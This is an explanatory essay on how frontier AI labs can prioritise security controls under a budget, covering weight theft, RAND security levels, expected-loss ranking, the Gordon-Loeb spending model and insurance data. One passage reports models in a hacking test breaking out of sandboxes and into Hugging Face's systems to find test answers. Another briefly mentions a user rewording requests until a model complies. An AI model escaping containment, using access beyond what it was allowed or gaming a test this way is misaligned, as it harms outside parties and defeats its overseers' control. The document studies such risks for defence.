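# How a frontier AI developer can rank security and safety controls under a fixed budget

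## What does a frontier developer have to protect, and from whom?

A frontier developer ("lab" for short) is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A lab holds assets that rivals, criminals and foreign governments would like to copy, and its models can also harm people outside the company. It can set up controls, which are technical or organisational measures that make these harms less likely or less severe. There are far more possible controls than any lab can put in place at once, so a lab has to choose among them based on what it is guarding and who might attack it.

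### Weights and insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, argued that they deserve special protection because they are the product of the data, computing power and methods that make a model expensive to build. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

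Theft of weights is permanent. After most breaches a company can change passwords and cancel stolen credentials, but a lab cannot update a stolen copy of a model, monitor its use or switch it off. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can remove the model's safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves also lack a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution.

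By 2024 RAND knew of at least one, and perhaps two, irreversible leaks of models that were then among the best in the world. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two counts are compatible if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft. Either way, there are too few known cases to estimate a rate of theft.

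The second asset is algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in the term new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it more cheaply. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance, nearly a threefold gain each year.

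Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models. The rival would still have needed chips, data and good engineers to use it, so the value of a stolen insight depends heavily on who gets it.

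The two assets also differ in how easily they leak. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers where a large transfer stands out. Some of the most important insights fit into a few lines of code or a casual remark. A lab may therefore reasonably decide to guard against much stronger attackers for its weights than for its insights.

### Four attack routes

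A lab has to consider four attack routes, or ways in which harm can come about. The first is outside intrusion. In May 2026 an automated worm spread through TanStack, a third-party software package, and reached Mistral. Tainted versions of Mistral's software kits for programmers were online for some hours. Mistral (2026) reported that the attack involved a developer's device and had no impact on the company's infrastructure. But according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, a group called TeamPCP took 450 code repositories, with about five gigabytes of internal source code for training and delivering models, and offered them for roughly $25,000. A lab cannot take back stolen code or weights, and in September code was on sale again. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that Mistral denied a new breach and that the files looked much like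 those from May.

An insider can take secrets without breaking in. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. Insiders can act out of anger, for money, under blackmail, or because a foreign intelligence service placed them in the job. When it came to protecting insights, the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about insiders, including staff who let something slip in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

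In user misuse, the attacker is a customer with a valid account. Suppose someone asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's network and keeps rewording the request until the model complies. The hospital is harmed, but the lab has lost no secrets. Users can also target the lab itself through distillation, which RAND lists as a way to steal a model. The attacker trains a copycat model on the original's answers.

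The last route is a model acting beyond its bounds, which until recently was mostly theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were supposed to work inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they exploited flaws in a shared software server, reached the internet, and used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test, and no person had directed them to do this. The first unintended internet access happened on 26 May, during earlier training, and one team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at the time. A security alert on 19 July led the company to uncover the July intrusions.

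Thiergart had urged labs a year earlier to treat AI systems inside a data centre as a new kind of insider. Like an employee, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) often has credentials and works inside the network. But background checks and employment contracts don't restrain it, and many copies can run at once. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists agents that act against the systems they run on as a danger that traditional security measures may not contain.

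### Four families of control

The controls fall into four families. Weight security makes the weights hard to reach and copy. It includes encryption, storage on a few dedicated machines, and an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Insider controls limit whom the lab trusts and with what, by screening new staff, narrowing access rights, and requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions. Monitoring means watching networks, users and models for signs of trouble. It includes safeguard classifiers, models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and a lab uses the results to decide which protections the model needs.

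| Family | Outside intrusion | Insider | Misuse by a user | Model beyond its bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Yes | Yes | Only against copying the model | Partly: hinders a model from copying itself out |
| Insider controls | Partly: a hijacked staff account opens fewer doors | Yes | No | Partly: narrow access rights can bind agents too |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations | Indirectly: show how much harm a stolen model could do | Indirectly, for the same reason | Indirectly: show what a user could get from the model | Indirectly: show what the model tends to do |

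Monitoring has a "yes" in every column, but the entries show only where a family of controls can act, not how well it works there, so they don't prove that monitoring is the best purchase. "Monitoring" also covers several products, and software that flags an odd login will not detect a customer asking about explosives. Evaluations differ from the other families because a test does not stop anyone. Testing can also create danger, as OpenAI found when it ran its hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

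### Five classes of attacker

Security that keeps out an amateur hacker will not keep out an intelligence service, so RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

- OC1 is an amateur attempt: one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. An SL1 system can likely stop it.
- OC2 is a professional's opportunistic effort: one capable hacker with tools already at hand, several weeks and up to $10,000. An SL2 system can likely stop most of these.
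- OC3 is the work of a crime syndicate, with ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or of an insider who has far fewer resources but much better access. An SL3 system can likely stop either.
- OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state-backed group: a hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million and a government's help, for instance in intercepting communications. An SL4 system can likely stop most of these, and the top nations can mount more than a hundred a year.
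- OC5 is one of the few operations that the most capable states put first: a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

The wording is weaker for the most capable attackers because the experts were less sure about them. They agreed fairly well about what weak attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. RAND also warned that the dollar figures can mislead, because a state that has already built its tools pays little to use them again.

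The scale first includes insiders at OC3. A lab that has reached SL2 as planned may still have no assurance against its own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in one class because robust defence against either requires comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

A lab has to decide which class of attacker to plan for. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques, which puts the standard close to OC3. Anthropic added that it expected to need a higher standard that holds against states. The threat from states already affects whom the labs hire, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*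 (Constantin, 2026) describes recruitment by OpenAI and Anthropic. Gekker and colleagues doubt that any company can withstand such attackers alone.

The scale has two limits that matter for a budget. It grades protection against theft but not against misuse through legitimate access, which RAND left out of scope, so a lab could reach SL5 and still sell a model that helps anyone build a weapon. It also measures attackers by their people and money, and AI is changing how much attackers can do with the same resources. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that observers put freely downloadable models only three to six months behind the ones that broke into Hugging Face. If they are right, one hacker with $10,000 may soon be able to do what RAND in 2024 expected of a larger team.

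### What a fixed budget means

The budget here is the money, skilled staff time, computing power and research speed that a lab can give up for protection over some period, say a year. Calling it "fixed" is a simplification, since managers can always decide to increase it, but within the period, whatever a lab uses for one control is unavailable for the others.

A developer can pay for hardware, guarded buildings and outside testers, but hiring experienced people is slow even when it has the money. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for a security team that includes people with concrete experience of advanced, persistent attackers. Few people have that experience, but former intelligence officers do, which helps explain why developers recruit them.

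Every safeguard classifier and every evaluation runs on chips that a frontier developer could otherwise use to train models or serve customers, a tradeoff that an ordinary company would hardly notice. After the July incident, OpenAI put significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. It also delayed some of its most advanced training runs, which slowed its research.

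Strict access rules also slow daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to become noticeable at the third of their levels for protecting insights. At the fourth and fifth levels, which limit travel, remote work and who may talk to whom, it would reshape how a lab operates. Their experts mostly agreed that such measures are burdensome and that strong security is necessary, but disagreed about whether the need justifies the burden in a given company. Thiergart, who wants labs to be able to reach SL5, thought that the extreme separation of information used in secret government programmes would reduce their productivity too much.

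A control may use little of one resource and a lot of another. A ban on USB sticks and personal laptops costs almost nothing but slows researchers down. A classifier barely affects researchers, but it uses computing power on every request it screens. Some protections can't be put in place this year at any price. Securing hardware supply chains and facilities, for example, would likely take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

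Each of RAND's levels is a bundle of measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly do not rank the measures within a level and leave that to each organisation. A lab partway up the scale might have enough money left for two more security engineers, a better classifier, or a month of outside testing, and would have to decide for itself which to fund first.

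## How is a control ranked by risk reduction per cost?

To choose between two more security engineers, a better classifier and a month of outside testing, a lab can estimate how much harm each would prevent and divide that by its cost. The calculation starts from the attack routes. For each route, the lab estimates the probability that harm comes about that way within the budget period, and the loss if it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss on that route, and the company's expected loss is the sum over all routes:

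expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

A control lowers one or more of the probabilities, or sometimes the losses. Its score is the reduction in total expected loss divided by its cost. The lab buys the control with the highest score, recalculates the other scores with that control in place, and repeats until it can't afford any more. The expected loss that remains is the residual risk.

As an example with invented figures, suppose outside intrusion has a 20% chance of costing the lab $100 million, and insider theft has a 10% chance of costing it the same amount. The expected loss is $20 million + $10 million = $30 million.

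| Control | Cost | Effect | Score at the start | Score after buying login keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical login keys for staff | 1 | Halves outside intrusion | 10 | – |
| Network monitoring | 2 | Halves outside intrusion | 5 | 2.5 |
| Two-person approval | 2 | Cuts insider theft by 60% | 3 | 3 |

The lab buys the login keys first and two-person approval second, which brings its expected loss down to 14.

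Cost is harder to measure than the table suggests, because controls also use staff time and computing power and slow down research. A lab can convert all of these into money, for instance by valuing a chip-hour at what a customer would pay for it, or it can set a separate limit for each. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026), a study of how well language models choose security controls, gave every control a direct cost and an "indirect" cost in operational overhead, and limited the two separately. With several limits, the lab has no single ratio to rank by and has to compare whole packages of controls.

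The probabilities are a bigger problem. Malacaria and Zhang note that nobody can observe exactly how effective a control is, so any optimum holds only for the assumed numbers. Even fairly large errors may not change a ranking, though. The login keys would still come first if their true benefit were 40% smaller than the lab had estimated, but the controls with ratios of 3 and 2.5 are too close to rank confidently. Where even rough numbers are missing, expert ratings can replace them, as in Gekker and colleagues' composite score. The formula doesn't apply directly to evaluations, because a test doesn't lower any probability until someone acts on the result.

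Even with perfect numbers, the rule can pick the wrong controls, and it does so in four situations that are common in security.

### Overlap

Login keys and monitoring each save 10 if the lab buys only one of them. Once the keys have halved the intrusion loss from 20 to 10, monitoring can only halve the remaining 10, so it saves 5. A lab that ranked the controls only once and bought from the top of the list would have chosen keys and monitoring, and ended with an expected loss of 15 instead of 14. The error grows as more controls act on the same route. Five controls that each halve a risk together remove 97% of it, while adding up their separate savings would give 250%.

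Recalculating after each purchase solves most of this problem, but not all of it. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, described the general case, in which each protection multiplies the probability of loss by some factor, and the factors multiply together if the protections are independent. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so on a single route a lab can score a control by dividing the logarithm of its effect by its cost. This sometimes changes the ranking. Suppose three controls that cost $1 million each would each halve a risk, and a fourth that costs $3 million would cut it by 90%. The ordinary score favours the first halving, which removes 50 percentage points per million dollars, against 30 for the large control. But all three halvings together leave 12.5% of the risk, while the large control leaves 10% for the same money. The logarithmic score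 correctly ranks the large control first, at 0.77 per million dollars against 0.69 for each of the small ones.

Multiplying the effects of two controls assumes that they work independently, which is a strong assumption. An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to switch off both the monitoring and the egress limit, so the pair would protect less than the calculation predicts. Other controls are worth more together than apart. Alarm software barely reduces risk without analysts to read the alarms, and the same is true of analysts without the software, so a lab that scores one item at a time may never buy either. The lab has to list such a pair as one item with one price.

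Adding up the routes can also count the same loss twice. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works through a case with two independent threats, which occur with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and each succeed one time in ten. Adding them gives a 17% chance of a breach, but the true figure is 16.28% if a second breach does no further damage. The difference is negligible when breaches are rare. Counting both breaches may be correct for stolen weights, since a second thief with different plans could do harm that the first would not.

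### Lumpy costs

Suppose a lab has a budget of 10. One control costs 6 and reduces risk by 9, and two others each cost 5 and reduce risk by 7. Their scores, risk reduction divided by cost, are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.4. If the lab buys the highest-scoring control first, it has 4 left and can't afford either of the others, so it reduces risk by 9. Buying the two cheaper controls instead would have reduced risk by 14.

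Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. Buying in order of the ratio gives the best answer only if the lab can buy fractions of a control. Here it would buy the first control and four-fifths of another, and save 14.6. A lab can buy some security in fractions, such as hours of an analyst's time, but it has to buy a guarded building whole.

If the list is short, the lab can solve this problem by having a computer try every combination. Twenty controls give about a million combinations, which a computer can check in seconds. Forty give about a trillion, which requires optimisation software. A slightly larger budget is also worth checking. With 11 instead of 10, the lab in the example could buy the first control and one of the others and save 16, so the extra unit of money would add two units of savings.

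### Attackers who switch

Adding up the risk from each route assumes that a different attacker uses each one, but a single group may compare several routes and take the easiest. Suppose a group could steal the weights through a supplier's software with a 0.5 chance of success, or through a deceived employee with a 0.4 chance, and will try only one. It would choose the supplier route, so the chance of theft is 0.5. If the lab closes only that route, the group turns to the employee and the chance falls by just 0.1, to 0.4. Closing only the employee route doesn't reduce the chance at all. Closing both reduces it by slightly less than 0.5, because no control closes a route completely.

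A lab that overlooks the switching will credit the first control with five times its real effect. A lab that allows for it but still buys one control at a time can undervalue controls that work best together. Suppose the loss from theft is 100, closing the supplier route alone saves 10, and closing both routes saves almost 50. Suppose also that two controls against customer misuse save 15 each, all four controls cost the same, and the lab can afford two. Choosing one at a time, the lab buys the two misuse controls and saves 30, although the two theft controls would have saved almost 50.

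Malacaria and Zhang's model is built around this problem. They draw the company's systems as an attack graph, a map of the steps that lead from the outside to a target. The chance of success along a path is the product of the chances at each step, and the risk is the chance along the attacker's best path:

risk = the maximum, over all paths, of (step 1 × step 2 × …)

The defender chooses the affordable set of controls that makes this maximum as small as possible. In the smallest example, a company can afford two of four controls, which lower the attacker's chance of success at a step by 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The best pair is the 0.4 control and one of the 0.1 controls, which is chosen over the 0.5 control because it is on the direct path to the database.

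They then compared ways of choosing controls across seven attack scenarios, including ransomware and a poisoned software supplier, at up to four budget levels. Buying the most effective controls first and buying the controls that cover the most steps both did worse than the optimum and performed unevenly. Neither method divides by cost, so the result doesn't measure how far the ratio rule would fall short of the optimum. It does show that a single criterion is unreliable if it ignores either the layout of the network or the strength of the controls. A panel of four language models rated the optimal choice furthest ahead of the rest at the moderate budget. That makes sense, because there are few choices to get wrong when the budget is very small, and the company can buy most of the controls that matter when it is large.

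Dedicated software is a safer and quicker way for an AI lab to rank controls than asking one of its own models. In these tests, the models came close to the optimum on small graphs but fell behind on larger ones. They were also easily misled when judging plans, and rated a poor plan much higher if it was labeled "optimal". The solver Malacaria and Zhang used can typically handle graphs of 20,000 steps and junctions in under four minutes.

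*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) describes a method that combines game theory with knapsack optimization. The method first models each control as a separate game between defender and attacker to find the best way to use that control, then selects among the solutions as in a knapsack problem. In a simulation with a well-known list of critical controls, it gave stronger security guarantees than knapsack selection alone.

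An attacker who knows every route and always takes the best one is a worst case. Amateurs tend to use whatever tool is at hand, so adding up the risk from each route is probably close enough for them. State-backed groups have time to look for the best route, so a lab that plans for them should use the maximum risk from any single route.

### Controls that take years

A control that will not work until 2029 prevents no losses in 2027. If a lab scores each year's options by the losses they prevent that year, such a control scores zero every year and the lab never starts it.

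A hypothetical secure facility costs 3, takes three years to build, and then saves 10 a year. A quick fix also costs 3 but saves 2 a year from the start. After one year, the quick fix has saved 2 and the facility nothing. Over five years, the facility saves 20 and the quick fix 10. But if the lab waits to start building until the end of the second year, when the danger has become obvious, the facility opens at the end of the fifth year and saves nothing within the five years.

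*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets priorities by lead time. This first draft of a standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level, concentrates on what a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware purchases and organisational capabilities. For example, security features in AI chips take years to develop, and a lab can influence them only if it talks to the chip maker during the design phase. The standard aims to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

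An early purchase is therefore an option that the lab may never use. The danger may take another form, or the design may turn out wrong. Thiergart and colleagues list open questions that could change the architecture, including whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. If no one can, training a model across several sites might become impractical. So there is a case for paying early for the parts that keep the option open, such as a suitable site or a place in the chip maker's plans, and waiting on the rest. In the formula, the lab should count losses over the whole life of a control and weight the later savings by the chance that it will need them. It should also note the last date it can start.

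### How large should the budget be?

The ranking says what to buy with a given sum but not whether the sum is sensible. Gordon and Loeb, both at the University of Maryland, built the standard model for that question. Let v be the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, z is the new spending, and S(z, v) is the probability that an attack still succeeds after that spending. The expected net benefit is

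(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Each extra dollar lowers S by less than the one before, so the company should spend until another dollar saves exactly one dollar. Under the ratio rule, this means stopping when the best remaining score falls to 1. In the login-key example, monitoring still scored 2.5 when the money ran out, so the budget was too small by this standard.

Gordon and Loeb then worked out the optimum for two families of functions:

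S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

Here α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. In both families, the best amount to spend is always below vL/e (where e is 2.718…), or about 37% of the expected loss without new spending, and often far below it. With β = 1 in the first family, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. If α is 0.00001, L is $400,000 and an attack is certain to succeed, the best amount is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. If an attack succeeds half the time, the best amount is about $41,400, or 21% of the expected loss.

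For the second family, with the same α and L, it is best to spend nothing when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. In the first case the information is already safe enough, and in the second it is too expensive to protect. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell a business unit, where so many people might leak the news that watching them all would cost too much. An algorithmic insight that most of a lab's researchers already know may also be too expensive to protect. A large gap in the defences is therefore not enough reason to spend, because the decision depends on how far the spending lowers the expected loss.

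Lelarge proved the 37% limit for a much wider class of functions, those that are "log-convex" in spending, meaning that the percentage by which each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk never rises as spending grows. Let z* be the best amount to spend, S* the probability that remains at that point, and r the ratio z*/(S*L). At the optimum, an extra dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it cuts the remaining probability by a fraction 1/(S*L). Every earlier dollar cut it by at least that fraction, so the original probability v was at least S* × e^r. Therefore z* = r × S* × L is at most vL × r/e^r. Since r/e^r is never larger than 1/e, z* is at most vL/e, or about 37% of vL.

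Lelarge also showed one way a log-convex function can arise. If a company can choose among independent protections and buy fractions of them, the best result for each budget follows a log-convex curve. The ratio rule also needs independent effects and divisible costs to work well, so where it fails because these are missing, there is little reason to trust the 37% either.

Gordon and Loeb had left open whether the limit held for every function that met their basic assumptions. It does not, as Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved with a threat that enough money can remove altogether:

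S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for spending below b, and zero from b onwards

As k falls towards 2, the best amount to spend rises towards 50% of the expected loss. A small change to the tail of the curve makes it fit Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions without moving the optimum. If k can fall towards 1, which breaks only a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the best amount approaches 100%. This happens because, when k is close to 1, each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left, so if it is worth spending anything, it is worth removing nearly all the risk. Hausken had found counterexamples earlier, but by changing more of the assumptions.

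Switching attackers weaken the limit further. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added a rational attacker to the model and found that a defender may do best to spend up to the entire potential loss. The spending level calculated from the original model was too low over broad ranges of vulnerability.

Gordon and Loeb assumed a single threat and no fixed costs, and wrote that their model was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. A company facing a catastrophe would also want to pay more than the average loss suggests, to avoid the worst case. These points count against using 37% as a ceiling for a frontier lab, because secure buildings have large fixed costs, state-backed attackers adapt, and the theft of a very capable model could be a catastrophe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless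 applies the rule to controls on AI agents, and calls a budget above a third of the expected harm "over-insuring". Its list of controls includes systems for recording what agents did, which have the kind of upfront costs that Gordon and Loeb left out. The advice to stop when another dollar saves less than a dollar is better supported, although a lab has to apply it to whole packages of controls when costs come in large steps.

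### Whose losses count?

A control's score depends on L, and a lab that counts only its own losses will get a different L from one that counts everyone's. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals a model, and the theft would cost the lab $1 billion and the rest of the world $20 billion. A $150 million control would halve that chance. It would save the lab $50 million on average, for a score of 0.33, so a profit-minded lab would reject it. Counting everyone's losses, the same control would save $1.05 billion on average, for a score of 7.

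Counting everyone's losses, rather than only the lab's, also changes the order of purchases. A control that protects a trade secret might cost $40 million and save the lab $80 million. It scores 2 and ranks first if only the lab's losses count. When everyone's losses are included, it scores at most 2, because a rival may gain some of what the lab loses, and it ranks well below the control against theft.

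Economists have found the same underspending in several settings. In Lelarge's model of firms on a shared network, each firm invests too little in security because it isn't paid for the protection this gives its neighbours. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 Bank of Canada paper, finds that firms also underinvest when their clients can't see how much they spend on security. In the paper's model, a regulator can correct this by requiring a minimum level of spending or by shifting losses from clients to firms. Shifting losses would work less well for a frontier lab if the harm exceeded what the company could pay, or if the victims had never been its customers.

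Other dangerous industries have faced this problem for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors, and draws on 17 interviews with people in government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Most of these rules exist because regulators or industry bodies concluded that companies would not protect themselves enough without them. For example, the owner of a high-risk chemical site would bear only part of the damage from an attack, and more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such a site.

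The electric grid shows how weak voluntary standards can be. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry set up its own reliability standards, but some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. One careless utility could also endanger all the others, and AI labs may have a similar weak-link problem. If several labs hold models of similar ability, a thief who finds one lab well guarded can try another, so the first lab's security spending reduces overall risk only a little until the others catch up. Mitch and colleagues add that a lab may hold back on security if it believes its competitors are doing so.

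Regulation changes a company's ranking in two ways. A fine, or the threat of losing a licence or a government contract, raises the company's loss from a breach, and so the score of every control that prevents one. A compulsory standard takes some controls out of the ranking, because the company has to buy them whatever their score. Neither works well unless someone checks that companies comply. The US Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance, and when auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found some without multi-factor authentication. Fixed requirements can also lead companies to focus on meeting them instead of asking what would reduce their risk most.

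Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards for AI to provide the most security but place the heaviest burden on industry. They expect certification by an industry body to provide less security with a lighter burden. They base this judgement on design and incentives, as there was too little public data on security performance to tell which existing regime protects best.

A lab can calculate both scores, one counting only its own losses and the other counting everyone's, without waiting for a regulator. Shareholders have no financial reason to fund a control that scores below 1 on the company's own losses, even if it scores far above 1 on everyone's. Such a control is likely to be among the first cut when money is tight, unless the lab's leadership has committed to it in advance.

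## Which ordinary cybersecurity controls go with fewer breaches?

To score a control, a lab needs to know how much it lowers the chance of a breach. For ordinary company security, researchers and insurers have tried to measure this by comparing organisations with and without the control. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected these results from academic papers and from reports by insurers and security companies. They included a study only if it covered real systems facing real attackers, tested security controls, and measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, so a test of whether antivirus software recognises a certain virus would not qualify. They also excluded studies from before 2017, because the spread of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, may have made older findings useless.

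Eighteen studies remained, eleven from industry and seven from universities, with 128 variables in total. Some counted insurance claims and others counted infected computers, so Woods and Seymour couldn't average the results. They grouped similar variables and looked for groups that consistently ranked near the top across studies. Attack surface management ranked first and patch cadence second.

### Fewer openings, faster fixes

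A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in. A company shrinks it by hardening its systems, which means closing unused network ports, removing software it doesn't need and replacing unsafe default settings. Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman followed Fortune 500 companies over time and found more signs of compromise on networks with more open ports. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer claims data from Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders. Many companies let staff connect from outside through a virtual private network (VPN). Those whose VPN login page was open to the whole internet were three to four times more likely to have an incident. Companies with exposed remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer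 remotely, were three to eight times more likely to file a claim.

Part of a company's attack surface comes from its size, and hardening can't remove it. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues studied web hosting companies and found that the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security measurements explained only another 3%. Comparing companies without accounting for size can therefore easily make a control appear to cause breaches that happened because the company was large.

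Patch cadence, or how quickly an organisation installs fixes for known software flaws, was the second-best predictor of insurance claims in two analyses that used scans by different companies. Coalition (2023) found that policyholders with at least one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. Those running software that its maker no longer issues fixes for were about three times as likely to have an incident. Woods and Seymour give the exact ratio for claims as 3.69, the highest for any variable Coalition tested.

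Both results make technical sense, since an intruder needs an opening and often a flaw to exploit. But they rank high partly because they are easy to study. Anyone can scan a company's ports and software versions from outside, while researchers need the company's cooperation to learn how it restricts its staff. Woods and Seymour call this the searchlight effect and warn against reading much into the lack of findings about internal controls.

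### Reading the insurance ratios

The best-known numbers come from an insurance broker that could see inside its clients, at least through their own answers. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, analysts matched a security questionnaire with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question they calculated

ratio = chance of a claim without the control / chance of a claim with it

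A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim. Claims here include events that a client reported but that caused no insured loss.

| What the company reported | Ratio | Companies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce and restore secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers (privileged access management) | 2.92 | 35% |
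| Advanced security software on computers (endpoint monitoring) | 2.23 | 82% |
| A security team, in-house or hired, that receives alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year (training) | 1.76 | 89% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multi-factor authentication in three areas | 1.44 | – |

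Hardening ranks first by a wide margin, but only 4% of companies lacked it. Overall, 9.6% of companies had an event that year. If that rate applies to the companies in the table, the ratio implies that about 45% of those without hardening tools had an event, compared with 8% of those with them. The 4% are a small and probably unusual group. A company that can't enforce its own settings is likely to neglect other security measures too, and any of those gaps may have led to its claims.

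The high ratio is also of little use to the 96% of companies that already have hardening tools. If the ratios show cause and effect, which is a generous assumption, giving hardening tools to every company that lacked them would have lowered the overall rate from 9.6% to about 8.1%. Doing the same with privileged access management, which two-thirds of companies lacked, would have lowered it to about 4.3%. So privileged access management, which had the second-highest ratio, was the better prospect for a typical client.

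There are good reasons to doubt that faster fixes explain the better results. Companies that aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week had a larger advantage over other companies than those that aimed to fix critical flaws within a week. Critical flaws are more dangerous, so if the fixes themselves explained the difference, fixing critical flaws quickly should have given the larger advantage. A likelier explanation is that only the most diligent quarter of companies hurried to fix the less severe flaws, and that they were diligent about the rest of their security too. This is confounding, in which a third factor (here, general competence) produces both the control and the good result. The question also asked about targets, which companies may miss.

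Marsh McLennan examined each control alone and warned readers not to multiply the ratios. Multiplying the top five would imply, implausibly, that a company with all five has less than a hundredth of the risk of a company with none. Each ratio already includes the overlap between controls that the lab has to handle by recalculating its scores, and nobody outside Marsh McLennan can separate it out.

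### Why does multi-factor authentication look so weak?

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from an app or a physical key. Meyer and colleagues studied accounts on Microsoft's login service and found that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. At Google, Doerfler and colleagues found that device-based MFA stopped 94% of phishing attacks, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving up a password. In the insurance data, however, MFA's ratio of 1.44 means only 31% fewer claims, and Woods and Seymour describe it as the least effective of the eleven controls tested.

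MFA's last place is partly a result of how the broker published its results. The questionnaire has hundreds of questions, but the report lists only the ten with the highest ratios, then discusses MFA separately to explain why it is not on the list. Any control would probably come last against ten chosen for their high ratios. MFA may have done better than many controls that the report leaves out.

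Microsoft's 99% and the insurance result of 31% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. MFA protects accounts, and an intruder who exploits a software flaw may not need one. In Coalition's ransomware claims from 2025, attackers got in with stolen credentials 27% of the time and through software exploits 38% of the time. Even if MFA had blocked 99% of the logins with stolen credentials, it would have prevented only about 27% of those incidents. This is close to 31% partly by luck, since the years and the kinds of claim differ.

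Patchy use explains some of the rest. If a company protects 95% of its accounts, an attacker can look for one of the others. The 1.44 ratio applies to companies that required MFA for all three of remote logins, administrator accounts and access to sensitive data. The separate ratios were 1.25 for remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for sensitive data. A ratio below 1 means that companies with the control had more claims. Requiring MFA would not cause break-ins, so the two ratios below 1 must reflect chance or some other difference between the companies, such as the most attacked ones adopting MFA sooner. The 1.44 may be distorted in the same way, so it supports using MFA everywhere but is poor evidence of how much that helps.

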